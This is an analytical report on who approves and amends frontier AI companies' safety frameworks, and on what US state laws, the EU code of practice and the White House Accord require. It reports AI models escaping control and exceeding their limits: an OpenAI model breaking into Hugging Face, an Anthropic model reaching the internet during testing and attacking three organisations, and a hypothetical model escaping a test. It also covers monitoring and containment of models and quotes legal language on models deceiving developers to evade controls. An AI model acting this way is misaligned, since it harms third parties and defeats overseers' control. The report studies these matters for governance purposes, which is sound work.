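| 3.3 (26 May) | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; revised the rules for reports on individual models | Mixed |
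| 3.4 (8 July) | Made the AI research threshold harder to meet; limited who sees full Risk Reports; allowed reports to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; required disclosure of redactions; let reviewers divide a report among themselves | Mostly looser |

The sentence about pausing in version 3.1 only confirms that Anthropic may pause, which it could already do, so it adds no new safeguard. Version 3.2, by contrast, gave another body a power that the executives can't take back without the board's approval.

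It can be hard to tell whether a revision raises or lowers a threshold, and Version 3.3 is an example. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The newer definition covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so it includes less extreme disasters. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, from the weapon's design through its use.

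A model that could replace such a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. A model that made an expert team much faster at developing something far worse, but couldn't replace the specialist, would cross only the old one. Anthropic explained the change as a way to "better track the threat model of concern". That is a reason to revise the definition, but readers can't tell from it whether the change made the threshold easier or harder to cross for the models Anthropic had at the time.

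The AI research threshold also changed in a less visible way. In version 3.1, a doubling in the speed of progress counted if the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration. By version 3.4, the trend had to seem "likely to lead" to it. The new wording fits the reasons Anthropic gave for its July change, but the changelog doesn't mention the higher standard of proof, so a reader would have to compare the two versions line by line to notice it.

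Some of the July changes have good practical reasons. A report is hard to finish if it must describe the company as it is on publication day, and Anthropic said the 30-day allowance would help it be more thorough. If several reviewers share a report, a biologist doesn't have to judge the section on AI research. But no reviewer has to read the whole report, so an assumption in one section that contradicts another section may go unnoticed.

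If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the board approved every version issued after the policy's new rules took effect, about one a month on average. The changelog doesn't record when the directors voted, whether any objected, or what the Trust advised. Frequent amendments let a company correct mistakes quickly, but they also make it easier for directors to treat approval as routine.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

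On 18 August 2026, while Astra was still in testing, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. It wanted to combine its safeguards for training and release in one document and to reflect the capabilities of future models. It planned to involve outside organisations but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing text dated from 2023, although OpenAI had published a revised edition in April 2025.

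No new edition of the framework had appeared by early December. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and accepted its safeguards under the old edition. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and guards against misuse after release. The paper covers some of the same topics as the promised rewrite, but it describes current practice and does not amend the framework.

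In the meantime, OpenAI has been working under stricter rules than the framework contains. For example, it now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that no such monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The company was right to fix this before revising the framework. But until the framework includes the rule, OpenAI can relax it without amending the framework.

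The delay also means that whoever writes the missing standard for Critical models will know exactly which safeguards Astra had. It would be tempting to set a standard that Astra already met, since a stricter one would imply that OpenAI had released the model too early.

### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks include clauses that let a company change its safeguards in response to what its rivals do. These clauses work like amendments agreed in advance, because they allow the company's obligations to change without a revision to the text.

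OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards after a rival's careless release, but it sets real conditions, especially the public announcement. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but the minimum this requires depends on the least careful competitor. If that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective.

Anthropic has three commitments about competitors, and all of them can only add to its duties:

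- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
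- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose four companies, including Anthropic, are about to develop highly capable models. Two of the others have excellent safeguards and the third has poor ones. Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor is careful, so neither of its commitments to delay applies. This is the most likely situation in a crowded market. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in, and says it would strongly consider pausing even when neither commitment applies.

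Anthropic has less need than OpenAI for a clause that lets it lower its safeguards, because version 3.0 already removed most of the fixed safeguards such a clause would apply to. Its closest equivalent is the marginal-risk argument, which requires the consent of the board and the Trust when it plays a major role. OpenAI's framework doesn't require directors to approve the use of its clause.

A single careless release by a competitor can weaken the obligations of both OpenAI and Anthropic. It could give OpenAI grounds to reduce its safeguards, and Anthropic would no longer have to match the careful companies, because not all its competitors would be careful. Each company also has to judge its rivals largely from what they publish, and rivals redact their reports.

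### Do companies loosen the rules as models approach them?

The timing of several changes supports this charge. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards 52 days later, by which time the promise would have required it to define the tests for the next level. Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it. Google rewrote its weapons threshold the month after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert. Meta and xAI also removed firm commitments from their frameworks, including Meta's promise to stop development.

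Companies reply that they wrote the early rules when they knew very little. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that many of the dangers in OpenAI's 2023 text were theoretical then. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment every three months. The company found that this pushed staff to run tests often instead of improving them, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic had chosen that trigger while it was still working out what the real threats were, and later decided that the ability, at the level it had specified, didn't justify stronger safeguards.

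Both changes made the policy less demanding, and both were reasonable. A company that could never correct a bad threshold would either waste effort on harmless models or start ignoring its own policy. Experience has also led companies to tighten their rules, as OpenAI did with monitoring after the Hugging Face incident.

The reply justifies some changes much better than others. A company learns where the danger lies by testing real models, so it can justify moving a threshold or replacing a test. It learns much less from testing about who should approve a response plan, or whether to stop work when safeguards aren't ready. Google's 2024 promise to pause didn't depend on knowing less about AI, and nothing in its published test results explains why the promise later disappeared.

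Anthropic's AI research threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic raised the threshold in July and reported in August that it had not met it. The timing looks suspicious, but if Anthropic had wanted to avoid reporting that the threshold was met, it would have had little reason to announce in November that it had met even the stricter version. The July wording may still have delayed that announcement by several months. Anthropic could show whether it did by publishing what it would have concluded in August under the April wording.

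### What a good changelog would record

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can adapt to European and Californian rules. METR doesn't present it as an ideal policy, but its section on updates is more demanding than those in most companies' frameworks. Every new version gets a number, a date, and an explanation of how and why it changed. Both the people who oversee risk and those who independently check the company's controls must approve the new version. The company reviews the framework every year and also reassesses it after a serious incident or near miss that casts doubt on its safety, including one at another company with similar models.

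The template's changelog is a good model because METR states plainly what it removed. The August 2025 entry includes "removed red-teaming" and "reduced public transparency requirements", and links to a line-by-line comparison with the previous version. Such a comparison would make it easy to spot a change from "could" to "likely".

METR's separate template for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier requires a committee to approve each update at least two weeks before it takes effect. Under that rule, a board that approved Anthropic's narrower security standard on 14 May 2025 could not have put it into effect until 28 May, six days after the launch of Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard, postpone the launch or plan the change earlier. A waiting period should apply only to changes that loosen the rules, because delaying urgent new safeguards would do harm.

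A changelog should also record what the company knew about its models when it made the change. For the invented company, a useful entry might look like this:

> The board approved version 2.4 on 3 March, by five votes to two, and it takes effect on 17 March. It loosens the rule by raising the danger level on the hacking test from 80 to 95, because outside experts found the tasks much easier than real attacks. The head of testing proposed the change. Our best model currently scores 82, which is above the old level and below the new one.

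None of this would help an attacker, and it would take a few minutes to write. An outsider could see that the change benefits a model the company already has, that two directors voted against it, and that there is an expert finding to ask about. Keeping even a simple record accurate takes some care, though. The front page of METR's template lists its last update as 18 November 2025, but the newest changelog entry is dated 26 November.

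## What do laws and codes require of internal approval?

None of the main laws and codes on frontier AI names the person who must approve a response plan. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them choose the approver. The European Union's code of practice goes further by committing companies that sign it not to proceed with a model until they have found its risks acceptable, and to divide responsibility for those risks internally. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for a particular structure, including a board committee, but it is voluntary.

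It makes a large difference whether a company must describe its approval process, follow the process it described, or use a particular one. Suppose the invented company writes in its framework that the chief executive approves releases after hearing from the safety council. If the law only requires a description, publishing that sentence is enough. If the company must also follow its framework, the chief executive breaks the law by releasing a model without hearing from the council. But only a law that requires a particular process would prevent the company from writing a framework that gives the decision to its head of sales.

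| Instrument | Describe a process? | Follow it? | Have a particular one? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No set approver, but directors must receive staff safety complaints | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (mostly from 2028) | Yes | Yes | No set approver, but an outside audit every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
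| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, for signatories | Risks must be acceptable before work proceeds; four divided responsibilities | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | No | No | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee, all voluntary | None |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025).

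The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and the internal governance that ensures staff carry out the process. The passage closest to approval covers reviewing test results and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify who reviews, who decides, or what happens if they disagree. The company also sets its own thresholds, which may have several tiers but need not include an alert threshold.

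The duty to comply makes a voluntary promise enforceable. If a large developer breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's rule that the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision is specific enough to break. Google's promise that an "appropriate governance function" will accept the risk is much harder to break, because almost any group of managers might qualify.

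The law therefore gives companies a reason to write less, because naming a council now creates a legal risk that vaguer wording avoids. Google removed the names of its three councils in September 2025, the month SB 53 became law, but nothing public connects the two events.

SB 53 limits this problem a little by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could face a penalty for announcing that its safety council had approved a model when the council had only attended a presentation, even if the framework never mentioned the council.

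The law also covers fewer dangers than most company frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

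A model that helps a human hacker doesn't clearly fit any of the three outcomes in SB 53's definition. The hacking alerts for Gemini were about that danger, so it is debatable whether the law requires Google to follow its framework when such an alert goes off. Manipulation and faster AI research also fall outside the definition unless they lead to one of the three outcomes.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require a director or anyone else to approve the change.

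SB 53 gives directors a definite role only in whistleblower reporting. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers and violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A safety tester who believes an executive ignored the framework can therefore reach the board, although the board may not hear about it for three months.

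An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill in 2024, so a law prescribing how companies approve models might not have passed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called the law "foundational but limited" and questioned whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks. That doubt is justified at least for approval, because disclosure can reveal that a company has a weak approver, but SB 53 does not let the state require a stronger one.

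### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers nearly the same subjects as California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The difference could matter to Google, because its governance section has three sentences and names nobody, and New York could reasonably find that this isn't detailed.

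New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can write rules. It can consider new reporting and publication requirements, so it could probably make companies disclose which executive or council approves a model. It is less clear that it could make a company change its approver, because its extra powers mainly concern information.

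Every large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's major owners and three contacts for official inquiries. It doesn't have to name the people who approve models.

The tougher version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required companies to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The rewritten law has neither provision. Its maximum fines are also a tenth of what the legislature first passed: $1 million instead of $10 million for a first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that, unlike earlier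 drafts, the law has no outside audits or whistleblower protections.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Whistleblower duties and a disclosure statement are required from January 2027, and the framework and the audit from January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

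The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before its final passage, sets out the details of the audit. The company hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important departures, and recommend improvements.

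The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to addressing who has real authority. If Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk could object to a release but not stop it, an auditor could describe that as a weakness. But Meta would not have to give the Director a veto, and it could pass the compliance part of the audit by following its framework exactly.

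An annual audit also comes too late to affect most decisions. A company could release a model in February 2028 and receive the auditor's report in December. It would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report could still influence the next release, especially if the auditor found that executives had approved the previous one without reading the test results.

Illinois's penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can bring a case, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a vendor's summary of the law. Since the largest developers operate in all three states, Davis Wright Tremaine expects the laws to work together as a national standard. A company that wants a single process would follow the strictest rule on each point: New York's level of detail, Illinois's audit and California's whistleblower channel.

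### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice explaining how they can do this. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure.

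For each systemic risk, a company defines tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. It can use a different kind of criterion for some risks, but not for the four that the code lists: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach it.

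That estimate is the closest thing in the code to an alert threshold. The company must also run lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training or a set period of time. It chooses these points itself but must justify them.

Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of its tests and for abilities that may emerge later. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with development, use or release until it has fixed the problem. It can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. None of the three American laws contains such a rule. The code also covers development, a stage for which Google's framework has no approver and OpenAI's practice has been hard to trace. The code's main weakness is that the company both defines the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

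The company must explain each decision in a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office. The report covers why the risks are acceptable, what could make them unacceptable, and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The AI Office may therefore learn who approved a Gemini model even though the public can't. Companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

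### Who does what under the code?

The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It lets companies adapt the arrangement to their own structure, but presumes that they comply if they follow a suggested model. At the invented company, it might look like this:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's risk committee | Supervises how executives manage the risk |
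| Ownership | The heads of research and product | Manage the risk and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who doesn't run research or products | Helps the owners and watches how they do the job |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Tells the board or another independent body whether the process is good enough |

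The separation between the owners and the chief risk officer is the most useful part, because it requires someone at executive level who isn't in charge of the product to watch the risk. But the code doesn't assign the decision to accept the risk to any of the four. Since the owners manage the risk, the head of product could declare it acceptable, and the chief risk officer would have no guaranteed veto.

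There is a case for having the people who run research own safety, because they know the model best and might treat safety as somebody else's problem if it belonged to a separate officer. But the arrangement works only if the other three are strong enough to challenge the owners, and the code can't guarantee that.

The code is stricter about revisions than the American laws. A company must assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or that staff aren't following it. Each new version needs a number, a date and an explanation, as in METR's template. The company must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The framework must describe how the company confirms an update, but the code doesn't specify whether the board must vote on it.

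### What signing means

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, while other companies have to show this in another adequate way. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, although it may be evidence that a company has broken the Act. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

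Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty, and NVIDIA wasn't on the list.

The Act's duties for these models began that month, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, and order a company to add safeguards or take a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) or €15 million, whichever is larger (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

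For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the same company could treat as a minor cost of launching on time.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and another that summer, in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitored use of their models.

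On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, it had not opened them. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these tests. The Act exempts research and excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. Legal experts therefore doubted in October that the Commission could act. But the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from "the development" of their models, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

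The answer will determine how much of the approval process the law covers. If the Commission is right, it could examine who allowed OpenAI to run its agents without the safeguards it used in its products. If the critics are right, the promise not to continue developing an unacceptably risky model may be unenforceable until the model is on the market, and a company could be careless for months without breaking the Act.

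### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

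The committee is to "oversee and receive reports" from the other layers and make sure the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It supervises the approvers but does not have to approve anything itself. This would change little at OpenAI, which already has a board safety committee, but could matter more at SpaceXAI, whose framework names no approver and gives the board no role.

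The Accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published the following deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

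The companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Illinois has rules on conflicts of interest and on what the audit must cover, while the Accord requires only that the auditor be independent. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about what it calls a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is a good one because a company could satisfy the Accord by hiring a lenient auditor.

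Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no legal duties, and its signatories agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A company can make its promises enforceable sooner by copying them into the framework it publishes under SB 53. If it then failed to set up the board committee, California could sue.

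### A threshold reached on a Monday

Suppose it is Monday 10 January 2028, when all three state laws are fully in force. The invented company is a large developer that operates in the three states and the EU, and it has signed the code and the Accord. Its new model, which staff already use internally, scores 82 on the hacking test, above the danger level of 80. The company wants to release the model on 24 January.

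| Regime | On the Monday | By the release on 24 January | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Follow its own framework; no report to the state | Publish summaries of the risk assessment, its results and the role of outside testers | Send a summary of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| New York | The same | The same | Send the summary to the new state office, normally every three months |
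| Illinois | The same | The same | Send the summary to the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months; undergo the annual audit |
| EU code | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable; no report merely because the model has reached a tier | Give the AI Office the Model Report or, if it agrees to a delay, an interim version | Deliver any delayed report within 15 business days, by 14 February |
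| Accord | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Report to the board committee, with no deadline |

The laws and codes all let the company choose who approves its response. The company must follow whatever process it has promised, and in Europe it must also judge the risk acceptable before continuing. It doesn't have to tell any government on the day it finds that its model has become dangerous.

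An alert threshold has even less legal effect. If the model had scored 64, just above the alert threshold of 63, the state laws would require a response plan only if the company's framework promised one. Google's framework does, so Google has to write the plan where SB 53 applies. It doesn't have to get the plan approved, because its framework no longer includes an approval step.

Now suppose that on Tuesday the company raises the danger level to 85, which puts the model below it. The company must give the AI Office the revised framework by 18 January, but the state laws give it until 10 February to publish the change and the reasons for it. By then, customers will have been using the model for more than two weeks. The summary published at launch might reveal the new level, but the laws don't specifically require that.

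On Wednesday the model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems. The EU code calls for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, by Monday 17 January, if the Act covers testing. The three states might not require a report, because their definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophic damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

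If the company lost control of the model and this injured someone, it would have to report the incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. If it found out at noon on Wednesday, it would have until noon on Saturday in those two states and until 27 January in California. If the incident put anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states would require the company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

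## Who can be held to account if the process fails?

Outsiders can name the office that approves a release, or narrow it down to two, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not at Google or SpaceXAI. Even where the approver is known, most of the people who check that approver's work can't stop a release, and it is unclear what would happen to an executive who broke the company's rules.

Accountability requires that people know who made the decision, that the decision-maker has recorded the reasons, that someone else can question those reasons, and that a bad answer has consequences.

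In the earlier invented example, the chief executive gave a hundred trusted customers a model that the safety council wanted to hold back for a month. If one of those customers used it to break into a hospital's computers, the board would know who approved the release. If the chief executive had recorded the reasons for overruling the council, the directors could judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time. Without a record, they would have to rely on the chief executive's memory. If the directors could ask questions but couldn't reverse the decision, cut a bonus or dismiss anyone, the chief executive might handle the next launch the same way.

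The three real companies perform unevenly on the first two parts. OpenAI didn't disclose whether the chief executive or a designee accepted Astra's safeguards. Anthropic must publish its reasons in Risk Reports. Google does worst. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the framework doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

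Consequences are the weakest part of accountability. Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when a reported breach is confirmed, but doesn't specify what that might be. Fines under the state laws and the EU's AI Act fall on the company, so an executive could approve a reckless release without paying a fine personally.

The ability to question a decision depends on who does the checking and on what terms.

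| Checker | Who appoints it? | What can it see? | What can it publish? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, as other industries use it | The company, with a reporting line to the board | How the company manages its risks | Usually nothing | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Information it demands from the company | Not specified | Possibly by delaying it; the full board can reverse a decision |
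| People who receive staff reports at Anthropic | Anthropic | Suspected breaches of its policy | Anthropic "may" announce serious ones | Only if they also hold another office, such as Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Almost the whole Risk Report | Anything that isn't confidential | No |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI chose the organisations | Agreed models, tests and records | Findings, after any redactions | No such power announced |

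### Internal audit

An internal audit function is a permanent team that examines how well a company manages risk. It reports to the board, usually through an audit committee, so that it doesn't depend on the executives whose work it examines. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should adopt this practice from other industries before inventing anything new.

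Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, relies on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) had already applied the model to AI. The first line is the people who run the product, the second is those who help and challenge them, and the third is internal audit, which stays out of daily operations. These lines correspond to the ownership, support and assurance roles in the EU's code of practice.

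An internal auditor at the invented company might check whether the safety council received the hacking test results before each of the last ten launches. The auditor wouldn't rerun the tests. If the results came too late for three launches, the board would learn that the council's advice was less reliable than it seemed, even if all ten models proved harmless. Schuett also suggests that auditors could give staff a contact outside management for complaints.

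The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries, where studies that Schuett cites link it to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may simply be more likely to invest in it. Schuett concedes that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

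*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices such as how much technical information auditors need, whether they should come from inside or outside the company, and how often they should conduct audits. An outside firm may be more independent, but hiring one gives more people access to the company's secrets. An annual audit might not examine an episode like Astra's release until long afterwards.

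The Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks in November 2025 and found no mention of an audit function in Meta's or xAI's. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks provided for audits, mainly of security. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice should have someone responsible for assurance, so some may have appointed an auditor without announcing it.

### Boards and their legal duties

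A board committee has more authority than an auditor because its members sit on the board, which can usually dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign website critical of the company, objects that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They have to put the Foundation's mission first in one role and consider investors' returns in the other. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation had a year to add a director who served only the nonprofit. It appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline.

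According to the website, the appointment may have been partly a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. Even if that's true, the appointment was useful because a director who understands the tests can question a result without relying on the people who produced it. However, the nine other directors can still outvote the two independent ones.

Courts can also hold directors to account. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, the main standard comes from the 1996 Caremark case. Directors breach their duty if, in bad faith, they never set up a system for learning about serious risks, or have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process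 for hearing about food safety.

An AI company's board that never discussed dangerous models might be in a similar position. A board that has a safety committee, reads the reports and then lets a bad decision stand is much safer from a lawsuit, because an honest misjudgement isn't bad faith. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people its model harmed. The cases can still change how a company works, as the antitrust suit against Alphabet's leaders did.

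### What staff can report

Directors may never hear that someone skipped a test unless an employee tells them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a procedure for staff to report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a director.

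When an employee reports a possible breach, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the employee from retaliation. Every quarter it updates the board on these reports, including any it could not substantiate. Including those is a good rule, because directors may notice a pattern in five unproven complaints about the same team that they would miss in a single complaint. If a breach is real and creates a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly.

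The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

The policy guarantees that a director will receive a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the same decisions. An employee who thinks the chief executive ignored the policy may have to report it to the officer, who works alongside the chief executive, or to another executive. The board should hear about it in the quarterly update, which could come after the model's release.

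Anthropic has a separate noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, reviewed an earlier version. It found that people could report anonymously through an outside service, and that the policy seemed to cover research partners and testing organisations as well as employees. But the policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said it dealt with other misconduct under policies it had not yet published.

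That limit has mattered more since version 3 of the scaling policy replaced most fixed safeguards with the company's own plans. The two executives could follow every step, badly misjudge a risk, and still not have broken the policy, in which case an employee has no breach to report. California's whistleblower law gives employees another way to report the problem if the danger is serious enough.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* is broader, covering violations of law and company policy as well as serious risks to health or safety, and there is a separate process for AI safety concerns. OpenAI added an anonymous hotline in April 2024, and the policy recognises staff's right to go to government agencies. AIWI called it the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier developer, at a time when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. However, the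 company largely investigates itself, because its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of legal and policy violations.

### The firings at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge these protections. OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

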